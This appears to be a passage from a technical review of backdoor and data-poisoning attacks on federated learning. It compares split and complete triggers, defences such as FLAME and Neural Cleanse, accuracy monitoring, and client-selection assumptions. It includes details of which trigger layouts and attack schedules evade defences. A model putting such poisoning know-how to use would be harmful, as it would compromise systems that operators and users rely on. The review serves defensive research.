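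The first row reproduces the 2020 result that DBA lasts longer than a lone attacker. The second shows that the same four attackers would have done better without splitting the trigger. (The first two rows cover four seeds, because one of the lone attacker's runs failed.)

A lone attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers who each used the complete trigger, and was 6.7 points ahead of four attackers who split it between them (the difference between the last two rows). DBA's advantage in this test therefore came from sending four malicious updates, and splitting the trigger made the backdoor less persistent.

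### Combinations and overlapping shares

Splitting the trigger works a little better in attacks that give clients more than one piece. FCBA, from *Beyond Traditional Threats*, gives 14 attackers different combinations of four pieces. Lian and colleagues compared this with giving all 14 attackers the complete trigger. On CIFAR-10, the combinations were 9.1 points ahead after 100 benign rounds, and on Fashion-MNIST they were 1.9 points ahead and led in every seed.

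The combinations therefore add some strength to the attack, as FCBA's developers claimed. But most of its strength comes from the number of attackers, since replacing one attacker with 14 added 58.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 83.4 on Fashion-MNIST.

The attack was also stronger when each of four attackers had two neighbouring pieces of the trigger, so that their shares overlapped. On CIFAR-10, after 100 benign rounds, the success rate of this backdoor was 10 to 14 percentage points higher than that of a backdoor trained on single pieces. It lasted about as long as a backdoor trained on the complete trigger, with half as many trigger pixels in the training data. When Lian and colleagues made the number of trigger pixels equal, the overlapping shares outperformed the complete trigger in every seed.

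None of this shows whether an attacker would do better to split a trigger or to use a single client with a method designed for persistence. Lian and colleagues tried to test this by giving the lone attacker an adapted version of Neurotoxin, but it did worse on average than the ordinary attack in every configuration. They suspect their adaptation may fall short of the tuned original, so the question remains open.

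### Each piece becomes a trigger

Xie and colleagues described the pieces of a split trigger as weak triggers that activate the backdoor when they appear together. Lian and colleagues turned this into a test they call necessary composition. A model passes if the complete trigger succeeds at least 80% of the time and every smaller set of pieces succeeds at most 20% of the time.

For example, the complete trigger might activate the backdoor on 90% of images. If the best smaller set of pieces works on 15%, the attack needs all the pieces. If one piece alone works on 85%, that piece is a trigger in its own right. If the best single piece works on 50%, the pieces reinforce one another, but the attack doesn't need all of them.

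Lian and colleagues measured all 15 possible sets of pieces on 60 models from arm C and 60 from arm B:

| What the model responds to | C: trained on pieces | B: trained on the complete trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Needs every piece | 0 | 0 |
| One piece alone reaches 80% success | 19 | 0 |
| Partial response to smaller sets | 24 | 57 |
| Complete trigger below 80% success | 17 | 3 |

Among models in which the complete trigger worked at least half the time, the median ratio of the best single piece's success to the complete trigger's was 0.86 for models trained on pieces (C models) and 0.19 for models trained on the complete trigger (B models). Adding the other three pieces to the best one typically raised success by 13.2 points in C models, compared with 76.0 points in B models.

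Each attacker trains the model to label images containing its own bar as "bird", for example, and no training image makes that label depend on the other three bars. The separate triggers therefore work fairly well alone and somewhat better together.

The 2020 results are easier to reconcile with this than Xie and colleagues' interpretation of them. They reported that the complete trigger had a higher success rate than any single piece, which is also true of a typical model here. They showed a handwritten 4 whose classification no single bar could change, but a piece can fail on one image and still work on most others. They also noted that some pieces had low success rates, whereas the 2026 ratio uses only the best piece.

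In graph networks, Xu and colleagues found that single subgraphs often worked about as well as the complete trigger, even when a single attacker had trained on all the subgraphs together. In Lian and colleagues' image models, by contrast, single pieces of the trigger worked poorly after training on the complete trigger. Results for image patches may therefore not apply to other kinds of data.

The finding means that removing the complete trigger is not enough to show that the backdoor is gone. Attackers may also not need the complete trigger when they use the backdoor, and a single bar on CIFAR-10 has only six pixels.

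### When splitting helped

DBA's usual layout puts the four bars within a few pixels of one another in the top-left corner. Lian and colleagues also tried putting one bar in each corner of the image. The table shows the effect of splitting, again as C minus B after 100 benign rounds, with the two arms matched by updates:

| Data set and network | Bars close together | One bar in each corner |
|---|---|---|
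| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −16.5 | +10.0 |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −7.0 | +18.5 |
| GTSRB traffic signs, ResNet-18 | −1.3 | +2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| MNIST, CNN (two passes) | −38.3 | −35.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN (two passes) | −54.0 | −48.4 |

In the first four rows, the split trigger worked better than the complete one in every seed once the bars were in the corners. The fifth row is uninformative because both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. The last two rows again suffer from too little training, and nobody has repeated the corner test on those networks with more training passes.

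On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, moving the bars to the corners raised the complete trigger's success by 2.3 points and the split trigger's by 28.5. An intermediate layout, with bars eight pixels apart, gave splitting an advantage of 3.8 points. The advantage of splitting seems to grow with the distance between the bars, but bars in the corners are also closer to the edge of the image, and the experiment doesn't separate these two changes.

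Xie and colleagues' attack did badly with bars in the corners, which they thought might be too far apart for the network to connect. If each piece works as its own trigger, the network doesn't have to connect them, which may be why the layout succeeded in 2026.

The 2020 study also used scaled updates, one per attacker, while the 2026 study used unscaled updates over 200 rounds. Their results don't really disagree on MNIST, where the corner layout did badly in both. They conflict on CIFAR-10, and testing a scaled attack with corner pieces and matched attackers would help resolve this.

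### Split triggers against defences

Lian and colleagues ran arms B and C against four aggregation defences, using the layout with the bars close together. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at the end of the attack:

| Defence | Attack success, B | Attack success, C | Malicious updates accepted, B | Malicious updates accepted, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.4% | All | All |
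| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| Clipping with noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | All | All |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |

Clipping with noise accepts every update but weakens it. The other three defences, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust, accepted fewer split updates than complete-trigger ones, and the split attack did worse under every defence. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLAME accepted slightly more of the split updates, but all three defences kept every attack's success rate below 3%.

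These results are good evidence against the idea that splitting the trigger generally makes updates harder to filter. But Xie and colleagues based their 2020 claim on RFA and FoolsGold, and Lian and colleagues tested neither, so the results don't directly refute it. The runs with defences also leave out the corner layout, which favours the split trigger most.

The corner layout does appear in the tests of repairs to the finished model. One of them is Neural Cleanse (2019), which searches for a pattern that makes the model give the target label and then trains the model to ignore it. Lian and colleagues gave the server 100 clean images for this. The first two columns of results show the complete trigger's success before and after the repair, and the last shows how well the best single piece still worked in arm C:

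| Network and layout | B: complete-trigger training | C: training on pieces | Best piece afterwards, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, close together | 87.0% → 20.9% | 86.4% → 11.7% | 4.2% |
| VGG-11, close together | 81.1% → 27.7% | 75.4% → 19.0% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-18, corners | 85.7% → 35.4% | 92.7% → 58.4% | 11.2% |

No model showed the feared pattern, in which the complete trigger's success rate falls below 20% but a single piece still works at least half the time. With VGG-11, however, the best piece ended up slightly more effective on average than the complete trigger, so testing only the complete trigger would have understated how much of the backdoor remained.

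The corner-split backdoor resisted Neural Cleanse much better than the others. After the repair, its success rate was 23.0 points higher than that of the complete trigger in the same layout, and it was higher in every seed. It had been about seven points higher before the repair, which explains only part of the gap. The reason it survives is unknown. Two other repairs, fine-tuning and fine-pruning (which removes little-used parts of the network before fine-tuning), barely weakened any of the backdoors.

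### How far the results reach

The experiments test only small patches on images, not triggers in sentences or loan records, natural triggers such as sunglasses, or triggers optimised during training. The undefended runs all use plain averaging, and the attacks with several malicious clients use either 4 or 14 of them.

Five seeds is also a small sample. If splitting had no effect, all five would still show a difference in the same direction 6.25% of the time by chance, so one unanimous result is not strong evidence. The effect of adding attackers is better supported because it was unanimous in 30 combinations, although these shared some runs.

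The evidence for the two main findings differs in quality. Lian and colleagues fixed the settings of the 510-run main experiment before they ran the five reported seeds. They added the other 365 runs after seeing the main results, including those for the corner layouts, the scaled attack, the extra training passes and the repairs. They call this later evidence exploratory, and the corner result in particular needs an independent test.

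They also had to repeat all of the defended CIFAR-10 runs because their first program mishandled the running statistics that some networks use to normalise their inputs. The defence table above uses the corrected figures.

### What DBA's developers could reply

An appendix to the 2020 paper partly addresses this. Xie and colleagues had the lone attacker attack as many times as the DBA attackers, with a smaller share of poisoned images in each update. DBA did better on LOAN and MNIST, while the lone attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. In a second version, the lone attacker used a fraction of its data each time, and DBA lasted longer on all three image data sets.

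The first version is close to pixel matching, and its mixed results fit the 2026 finding that splitting has no consistent benefit. In the second version, each of the lone attacker's updates comes from less data, which also shortens its training, so DBA's advantage there could come from something other than splitting the trigger.

Xie and colleagues called the first version "not a totally fair comparison", because one client attacks several times while each DBA attacker attacks only once. This is a reasonable objection to arm A4, since a real server may take a long time to select the same client four times. It doesn't apply to arm B, in which four clients attack once each with the complete trigger and still do better than DBA.

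The other possible replies are inferences from the 2020 paper. The attack's developers could point out that Lian and colleagues used different learning rates and matched only the effective scaling of the original attack. That could change the size of the differences, so a replication with the original settings would be useful, but it wouldn't fix the 2020 comparison, which had no arm B.

RFA and FoolsGold have not been tested with matched attackers, so the claim that splitting the trigger helps evade those two defences remains open. The DBA paper attributes the attack's success against FoolsGold to the greater combined weight that several attackers can have, but four attackers with the complete trigger might have the same advantage.

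Finally, they could cite the corner results as proof that splitting can help. That would be a fair defence of the general idea, but it would not support the version of the attack they recommended, because their own tests led them to choose bars with small gaps between them over the corners.

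## Effect on main-task accuracy

Papers on backdoor attacks usually claim that the attack preserves main-task accuracy. How much this means depends on which model the researchers compare against, when they measure accuracy, and whether they check it for individual classes or only on average.

### Compared with which model, and when?

Researchers can compare an attacked model with the global model just before the attack, with a second training run that differs only in having no attack, or with a model trained centrally on all the data. The second comparison is the fairest, because gains from continued training can mask a loss caused by the attack. For example, if a model's accuracy rises from 88% before an attack to 90% twenty rounds later, but would have reached 92% without the attack, the attack lowered accuracy by two points.

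In the census experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues, accuracy was 84.8% without an attack and 84% under alternating minimisation. This 0.8-point gap may only reflect their stopping rule, because they ended federated training once a model reached 84%. The boosted attack left accuracy about four points below that target, which is much better evidence of damage.

Timing matters most for attacks that use large scaling factors. *Beyond Traditional Threats* reports that accuracy falls while the attackers plant the FCBA backdoor and recovers in later rounds, and concludes that the attack has minimal impact on the main task. That conclusion is fair for someone who uses the model after it recovers, but anyone who uses it in the attack round gets lower accuracy.

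### What an average can hide

Overall accuracy can stay nearly constant while one class gets much worse. In this invented example, a test set has ten classes of equal size:

| Class | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 92% | 78% |
| Each of the other nine classes | 92% | 93% |
| Average | 92% | 91.5% |

The average falls by half a point while accuracy on cats falls by 14.

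Uneven class sizes make it harder to detect an attack's damage from overall accuracy. The LOAN dataset, which Xie and colleagues used to test DBA, has nine classes, but the three largest contain more than 98% of the records. A model could misclassify every record in the other six classes, which include most of the late payments, and lose only about 1.7 points of overall accuracy. Xie and colleagues report that accuracy on LOAN didn't drop as they raised the scaling factor, and attribute this to the simplicity of the network. They may be right, but overall accuracy would hardly change even if the attack had made the model misclassify all the records in the rare classes.

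### How much accuracy varies without an attack

A small loss is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In *STAIN-FL*, a study of backdoors in video surveillance, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) put the normal round-to-round fluctuation in their system at 2 to 3 points.

The size of the test set also limits precision. If a model has accuracy p, its score on N random test examples has a standard error of

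√(p(1 − p)/N)

The standard error of a measured accuracy of 92% on 10,000 images is 0.27 percentage points. For 80% accuracy on 380 videos, the size of Kaur and colleagues' test set, it is about 2 points. Comparing two models is more precise when both are tested on the same examples, because the mix of easy and hard cases is then the same for both.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten sentence backdoors at once and report that main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%, which they call negligible because accuracy already varied a good deal. If they mean percentage points, the loss could be larger than it sounds, because their word-prediction model was right only about 19% of the time. Losing one point would mean losing about a twentieth of its correct predictions.

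### Why a backdoor can cost so little

Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the attack's success partly to the spare capacity of large networks, which can learn more than their main task. They point out that the usual measures of quality show how well a model has learned its main task but not what else it has learned.

A standard approximation shows why the extra learning can be cheap. When a model has converged, its main-task loss is near a minimum, so the slope is close to zero. Changing one weight by a small amount d then raises the loss by about

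½hd²

where h is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends in that direction. For a change of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 if h is 100 but by only 0.005 if h is 1. An attacker who can build the backdoor from weights with low curvature pays very little for it. Halving the change also cuts its cost to a quarter, which favours small steps over large ones.

The attacker trains on a mix of backdoor and ordinary images. Changes that harm the main task raise the loss on the ordinary images, so training tends to avoid them, and the attacker doesn't have to search for weights that can be changed with little effect on the main task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 backdoor images and 44 ordinary ones in each batch of 64. In DBA's main experiment on CIFAR-10, each attacker poisoned only five images per batch.

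Benign clients then repair much of the remaining damage. If the attack makes the model worse at recognising cats, every client with pictures of cats helps correct the error when it trains. Few or none of these clients may have images with the trigger, so main-task accuracy can recover while the backdoor still works.

Full averaging could restore main-task accuracy in fewer rounds than the slow server updates in DBA's single-shot experiments, but it would probably also erase the backdoor sooner.

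### Attack success and accuracy side by side

These are the main results for which the papers report some information about accuracy:

| Attack | Task | Attack success | Accuracy without the attack | Accuracy with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement with ten backdoors (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | Reddit word prediction | At least 90% for each | No figure for this test | Less than 1% lower |
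| Boosting (Bhagoji and colleagues) | Census income | High confidence in one wrong label | 84.8% | About 80% |
| Alternating minimisation (Bhagoji and colleagues) | Census income | Confidence of about 0.7 in one wrong label | 84.8% | 84% |
| DBA with a scaling factor of 110 (Xie and colleagues) | Tiny-ImageNet | Plotted only | No figure | 2.75% in the attack round |
| FCBA (*Beyond Traditional Threats*) | CIFAR-10 | 79.5% after 120 benign rounds | Plotted only | Falls, then recovers |
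| Layer Smoothing Attack against FLAME (Foroughi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 97.0% | No matching figure | 72.2% |

The rows do not form a ranking. The census figures concern a single targeted person, so they do not cover a trigger that works on many inputs. The Reddit and DBA accuracies were measured at the time of the attack, while FCBA's attack success was measured 120 rounds later.

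Foroughi and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with and without their attack under standard training and found no significant loss of accuracy. But the 72.2% in the table comes from a run with FLAME, so it should be compared with a FLAME run without the attack. It is also low for this kind of network, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues' federated ResNet-18 reached 91% on the same images, although they divided the data differently. The low accuracy matters because an attack that doesn't harm a weak model might still reduce the accuracy of a better one.

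### Sparse and continuous attacks in STAIN-FL

STAIN-FL uses Neurotoxin's idea of placing a backdoor in weights that benign clients rarely change much. Kaur and colleagues measured STAIN-FL's effect on main-task accuracy at two levels of intensity.

Four agencies jointly train a model to classify surveillance videos as normal or anomalous, with anomalies such as assaults, robberies and accidents. One compromised agency relabels its low-light videos of anomalies as normal, so the model learns to overlook such events in the dark. The agency then submits only its changes to the 5–25% of weights that normally change least, multiplied by 1.5.

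The data comes from UCF-Crime, a collection of 1,900 real videos, half of them anomalous. All four agencies take part in every round, and the compromised agency holds 38% of the clients' videos, more than any other.

Kaur and colleagues started the attack in round 50 of 1,000 and ended it about 30 rounds later. They compared a continuous attack with a sparse one, in which the attacker poisons only some of the rounds, but they don't specify the schedule. For each, they measured how far the average accuracy during the attack fell below the average of the five rounds before it. They also tried both attacks with FedProx, a version of federated averaging that penalizes each client's model during training for moving far from the global model.

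| Attack | Training method | Mean fall in accuracy | Equivalent number of test videos | Peak attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Federated averaging | 1.66 points | 6 of 380 | 56.7% |
| Sparse | FedProx | 1.03 points | 4 of 380 | 54.2% |
| Continuous | Federated averaging | 7.51 points | 29 of 380 | 77.1% |
| Continuous | FedProx | 4.23 points | 16 of 380 | 72.6% |

Under federated averaging, continuous poisoning raised peak attack success by about 20 points but made the fall in main-task accuracy more than four times as large. These figures are averages over five settings for the share of weights the attacker changes, with five runs per setting. Accuracy fell further as the attacker changed more of the weights.

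FedProx made the continuous attack less visible but did little to stop it. It reduced the loss of accuracy by 44% but peak attack success by only 6%. Kaur and colleagues think that its penalty restrained the poisoned updates. However, each client applies the penalty during its own training, so an attacker who controls a client could leave it out. The result doesn't show that FedProx would restrain an attacker who did this.

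Kaur and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it lowers accuracy by less than 5 points on average. Every sparse setting passed this test. Every continuous setting failed it under federated averaging. With FedProx, the continuous attack passed only when the attacker changed a small share of the weights.

The attack-success figures need some caution because even an unattacked detector misses some anomalies in dark scenes. Kaur and colleagues count every miss in these scenes as a backdoor success, without subtracting that baseline. If the baseline were 20%, for example, the sparse attack would have caused only about 37 points of its 56.7% peak.

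The same problem affects their claim that the sparse backdoor stays above 25% success for an average of 336 rounds. This figure counts every later round above 25%, even if they are far apart. By their other measure, the backdoor settles permanently below 25% after an average of 120 rounds. The two figures are compatible only if "settles" refers to a smoothed average, so that individual rounds can still exceed 25%.

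The number of later rounds above 25% was also similar for every combination of attack and training method, averaging 301 to 336. This would be expected if the model ordinarily missed nearly a quarter of dark anomalies. The errors in these rounds may therefore be largely ordinary ones, so the 336 rounds are weaker evidence of a lasting backdoor than they appear.

Natural triggers also complicate the accuracy figures. Some of the ordinary videos in the test set are presumably dark, so a working backdoor lowers main-task accuracy by misclassifying them. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from the backdoor itself rather than from damage to the rest of the model.

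### When accuracy does fall

When Xie and colleagues had the DBA attackers poison every image in each batch, the global model failed at its main task. It took 90 rounds to recover on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST, it did not recover during the test and labelled every image as a 2, which gave 100% attack success and about 10% accuracy.

An attacker who replaces the global model also overwrites what it had learned about classes missing from the attacker's own data. This may help explain why accuracy under DBA fell to 2.75% on Tiny-ImageNet, where random guessing would score 0.5%. Xie and colleagues noticed that larger scaling factors reduced accuracy more in more complex networks, and suggest that scaling disrupts more weights in them. But they also divided Tiny-ImageNet far more unevenly than the other image datasets, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01 compared with 0.5. A typical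 client would have had images from only a few of the 200 classes, so several passes of training on them could have reduced the model's accuracy on the rest. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

A high scaling factor doesn't always have this effect. It did little harm in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiment, where the attacker's model was already good at the main task.

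**Attacks before convergence.** Xie and colleagues found that accuracy stayed low and did not converge easily when DBA's attackers sent poisoned updates from the first round. *Beyond Traditional Threats* reports the same problem for early FCBA attacks on CIFAR-10. In both studies, the attacks therefore began after the model had converged, which makes the accuracy results more favourable.

With FCBA, main-task accuracy and attack success both fell sharply when the Dirichlet parameter was lowered to 0.1, which made client data very uneven. Some of the accuracy loss would occur without an attacker, because uneven data also hinders honest training. Measuring how much the backdoor added would require a run with the same data and no attack.

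### What defences do to accuracy

A defence has a cost even when nobody attacks. Measuring it takes four results, as in this invented example:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Defence | 89.0% | 89.2% |

The defence lowers main-task accuracy by three points in normal use. Reporting only the right-hand column would show a drop of 2.3 points, and reporting only the bottom row would hide it.

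In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task, median aggregation lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack, a relative loss of about one sixth. The attack with ten simultaneous backdoors lowered accuracy by less than 1%. An operator who judged the system only by its accuracy would therefore prefer the backdoored model to the one defended by median aggregation.

The effect of clipping and noise on main-task accuracy depends on the task. In the FCBA experiments, tighter clipping weakened the backdoor while main-task accuracy stayed stable, much as in the 2019 digit experiments. Adding more noise lowered both backdoor success and main-task accuracy. Accuracy fell more on word prediction in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, and the backdoor still succeeded 25% of the time at a noise level of 0.1.

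Filters can raise main-task accuracy during an attack, because they may remove harmful updates. In Foroughi and colleagues' tests of the Layer Smoothing Attack on VGG-19, main-task accuracy was 82.2% with Multi-Krum and 76.6% with plain averaging. The backdoor still succeeded 88.1% of the time with Multi-Krum, compared with 96% without it. Higher accuracy under a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence has removed the backdoor.

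Accuracy also depended on the choice of attack. With Multi-Krum and the same network, the older layer attack from 2024 left accuracy at 69.4%, nearly 13 points lower than the Layer Smoothing Attack did. Its attack success was also lower, at 56.8%, so attackers do not always have to trade main-task accuracy for attack success.

### What accuracy monitoring can detect

A server can test the global model after every round, even under secure aggregation, because it always sees the combined model. This would catch the attacks that reduce accuracy most, such as the one that lowered Tiny-ImageNet accuracy to 2.75%. The server could then return to the previous model and repeat the round with other clients. It would have to test often, since a check every 50 rounds could miss a drop that benign clients reverse in ten. To identify the responsible client, the server would also have to check individual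 updates.

Smaller losses are easier to detect as an average over many rounds. Suppose that accuracy normally varies by 2.5 points from round to round, measured as a standard deviation, and that the rounds are independent. The difference between a 30-round average and a five-round baseline then has a standard deviation of

√(2.5²/30 + 2.5²/5) ≈ 1.2 points

By this estimate, STAIN-FL's continuous attack with FedProx would stand out, because its mean accuracy loss of 4.23 points is about 3.5 standard deviations, yet it would be within Kaur and colleagues' 5-point limit. The sparse attack's loss of 1.66 points would still look normal. But with a 30-round baseline, the standard deviation falls to about 0.65 points, and even that loss would look suspicious.

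Real monitoring would be harder than this because the operator doesn't know when an attack begins, and accuracy may be rising anyway. Successive rounds also start from related models, so their errors aren't fully independent. The estimate still suggests that a fixed 5-point limit is looser than necessary.

Testing classes and conditions separately can make a small loss much easier to see. The sparse attack's loss was equivalent to about six of the 380 test videos. If all six were anomalies, the detection rate for anomalies would fall by about three points. If all six came from a hypothetical group of 40 dark anomalies, the rate for that group would fall by 15 points. An operator can group videos by lighting, location or crowd size without knowing which condition the attacker chose.

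Measuring accuracy on a test set can reveal a backdoor only if the set contains enough examples with the trigger. Ordinary images don't contain an artificial pixel pattern, so adding more of them would not reveal a backdoor that uses one.

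## Attack success when clients are selected at random

A client can affect the model only in rounds for which the server selects it, so the number of malicious updates that reach the server depends on both how many clients the attacker controls and how often they are selected. Lian and colleagues found that most studies of distributed backdoors report the number of malicious clients but not how often those clients take part.

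### Four attackers among 100 clients

Suppose an attacker controls four of 100 clients and the server picks ten different clients at random each round. The average number of attackers per round is 4 × 10/100 = 0.4. The chance that the server picks none of them is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.65

so at least one attacker takes part in about 35% of rounds. The chance that the server picks all four together is

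(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 1 in 18,700

| Attackers in the round | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65.2% |
| 1 | 30.0% |
| 2 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.005% |

An attacker who needs all four clients selected in the same round would wait 18,700 rounds on average. An attacker who can use them one at a time would get about 80 malicious updates to the server in 200 rounds, and usually between 63 and 97. If each client trains on one piece of a split trigger, it takes about 20 rounds on average for every piece to reach the server at least once.

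Random selection therefore seriously hinders short or synchronised attacks, but it hinders an attacker much less if they can wait to be selected and their backdoor persists between the rounds in which they take part.

### Experiments that force the attackers in

Xie and colleagues put all four DBA attackers into every round of their repeated attack on images, ten times as many as random selection would include on average. To average four malicious clients per round under random selection, the attacker would have to control 40 of the 100 clients.

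Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, say an attacker needs 71 of 100 clients to have at least four in a round 99% of the time. This is correct if the server can pick the same client twice in one round. If it picks ten different clients, the attacker needs 69.

Other distributed attacks make very different assumptions:

| Attack | How the attackers enter a round | Malicious updates in a round of ten |
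|---|---|---|
| DBA, repeated, on images | Always included | 4 |
| Cooperative DBA | Always included | 4 |
| CoBA | At random, 20% of clients | 2 on average |
| SATA | At random, 5 of 50 clients | 1 on average |
| The example above | At random, 4 of 100 clients | 0.4 on average |

Some studies of other backdoors instead include one attacker at fixed intervals, for example every tenth round. In their survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) complain that such inconsistent settings make it hard to compare methods or judge their relevance to real systems. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, adding attackers had a larger and more consistent effect than splitting the trigger, so a success rate means little without the number of malicious updates that produced it.

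Forcing the selection of attackers does not always increase their total number of updates. Lian and colleagues' 20 rounds of forced selection and 200 rounds of random selection both deliver about 80 malicious updates. Forced selection concentrates these updates in fewer rounds and leaves no benign rounds in between for the backdoor to fade.

In a second calculation, Chen and colleagues underestimate the chance of an attack lasting five rounds. They put it at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, if the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, but that is the chance of picking one particular client five times in a row. With ten malicious clients among 100, at least one takes part in 67% of rounds, and the chance that at least one takes part in each of five consecutive rounds is about 13%. The attack also doesn't need consecutive rounds.

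### BackFed's results under random selection

*BackFed* gives the attacker 10% of the clients and lets the server select clients at random. The attack lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 benign rounds. On CIFAR-10, the server selects ten of 100 clients per round, so it receives one malicious update per round on average. On FEMNIST, a collection of characters handwritten by 3,550 people, it selects 30 clients per round and receives about three malicious updates.

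This table shows attack success under plain averaging, averaged over the last 30 attack rounds, and how many benign rounds passed before it fell below 50%:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | Rounds above 50% | FEMNIST success | Rounds above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| DBA | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
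| IBA | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

Random selection doesn't prevent backdoors when the attacker has a tenth of the clients. IBA has the most impressive result in the table, but the backdoor doesn't account for all of its 100% success rate. IBA trains a second network to generate its triggers, and on CIFAR-10 such optimised triggers can fool the model on up to 60% of test images before the attacker has poisoned anything, because they are partly adversarial examples.

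DBA's persistence scores of zero can also be misleading. On CIFAR-10 its attack success peaked at 46.1%, which is too low to score above zero on this measure, however slowly the backdoor fades.

The benchmark paper attributes DBA's poor results to the loss of synchronised participation. It reports that DBA becomes stronger and longer-lasting under the original conditions, but gives no figures for this in the main text. The table compares a split trigger with other triggers, but the server selected the attackers at random in every row, so the table can't show whether forced participation would improve DBA's results.

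Lian and colleagues' results count against the explanation. They also selected attackers at random, with only four among 100 clients, yet by the end of the attack the split trigger did almost as well as the complete one on CIFAR-10. The amount of local training may matter more, though this is a guess that would be easy to test. Too little local training made the split trigger less effective on their small convolutional networks, and *BackFed* used a similar network on FEMNIST, where DBA failed completely.

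In the benchmark, how long Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted depended on whether the malicious clients shared one data set. With different data sets, each malicious client picks different weights to avoid, and together they change weights that benign clients use. An attacker who can communicate with its clients could fix this by sending them all the same data.

Defences that stop a single conspicuous update don't necessarily stop an attack spread over a few hundred ordinary-looking ones. On CIFAR-10, norm clipping reduced the success rate of a single scaled attack from 99.4% to zero, but reduced that of the repeated fixed-pattern attack only from 58.2% to 48.9%. The repeated attack succeeded more often against the median, the trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold than against plain averaging. The runs with defences included extra training to adapt the model to each defence, so the aggregation rule may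 not be the only cause of the difference.

### The 2026 study of practical conditions

Chen and colleagues make assumptions they consider realistic. The attacker controls 1% to 10% of the clients and can't see benign clients' updates. The server selects clients at random and uses federated averaging without a defence. They justify the lack of a defence partly with a survey of 14 federated learning platforms, only three of which list a robust aggregation rule such as Krum.

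One study ran six backdoor attacks on two image, two text and two tabular data sets, with ten of 100 clients taking part in each round. Its software supported only four of the attacks for text and tabular data. The study reports the average and standard deviation of attack success over the last 10% of rounds, rather than attack success in the final round.

In the "practical" setting, clients have uneven data, slow devices train for fewer passes, and some clients disconnect before submitting an update. In the "ideal" setting, the data is evenly mixed, except on FEMNIST, and every device is reliable.

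Several attacks succeeded almost completely on many data sets in the ideal setting. The practical results, which the paper gives as curves rather than exact figures, were much less uniform:

- On CIFAR-10 and both text data sets, several attacks still had high success rates.
- On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the edge-case attack remained effective, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse at every share of malicious clients.
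- On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, DBA did well at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point. Model replacement mostly failed.

Attack success also fluctuated widely on the image and tabular data. Having more malicious clients did not always help.

The study is good evidence that a single benchmark result can overstate how reliably a backdoor works. It is weaker evidence about random selection, because the server apparently selected attackers at random in both settings, and the stated differences between them are in data, devices and connections. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to attackers missing rounds, but to show this they would need a run in which attackers were forced to participate.

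The model-replacement results are also hard to interpret. The researchers rule out scaled updates as impractical, yet they include an attack that consists mainly of scaling and don't give the scaling factor. If they didn't scale the updates, the averaging formula predicts the attack's failure. They object that scaling harms ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't always do so.

The figures also seem to describe success while attackers can still take part, so they don't show how long the backdoors would last afterwards.

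### The 2022 critique

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021; published at a security conference in 2022) had already argued that research greatly exaggerated the danger of poisoning by realistic attackers. It tested only untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on all inputs.

Some earlier studies assumed the attacker controlled 25% of the clients. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device's software. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying them would cost $2.5 million, not counting the pay of engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with the app. They add that someone with this much access could make money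 more directly, for example by stealing passwords.

They found that, within these limits, even plain averaging reached high accuracy because many rounds contained no attacker. With norm clipping and other robust rules, the loss in accuracy was at most one percentage point.

Their figures for plain averaging aren't quite consistent. In the introduction, they report that model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowers accuracy on FEMNIST from 83.4% to 73.4%, but in the results section they give a loss of about two points. They also compare the highest accuracy a model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. This measure hardly changes if training goes well for 900 rounds and an attacker then ruins the model. It suits an operator who keeps the most accurate version of the model, but that version may contain a backdoor.

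Only some of the paper's conclusions apply to backdoors:

| Conclusion | Does it apply to backdoors? |
|---|---|
| An attacker can control only a tiny share of a large fleet | Yes, because the cost of a phone doesn't depend on the goal |
| Rare selection lets a model with plain averaging reach high accuracy | No, because a backdoored model can also be accurate |
| Norm clipping is sufficient protection | Not tested |
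| Limiting each client's data set stops data poisoning | Not tested |

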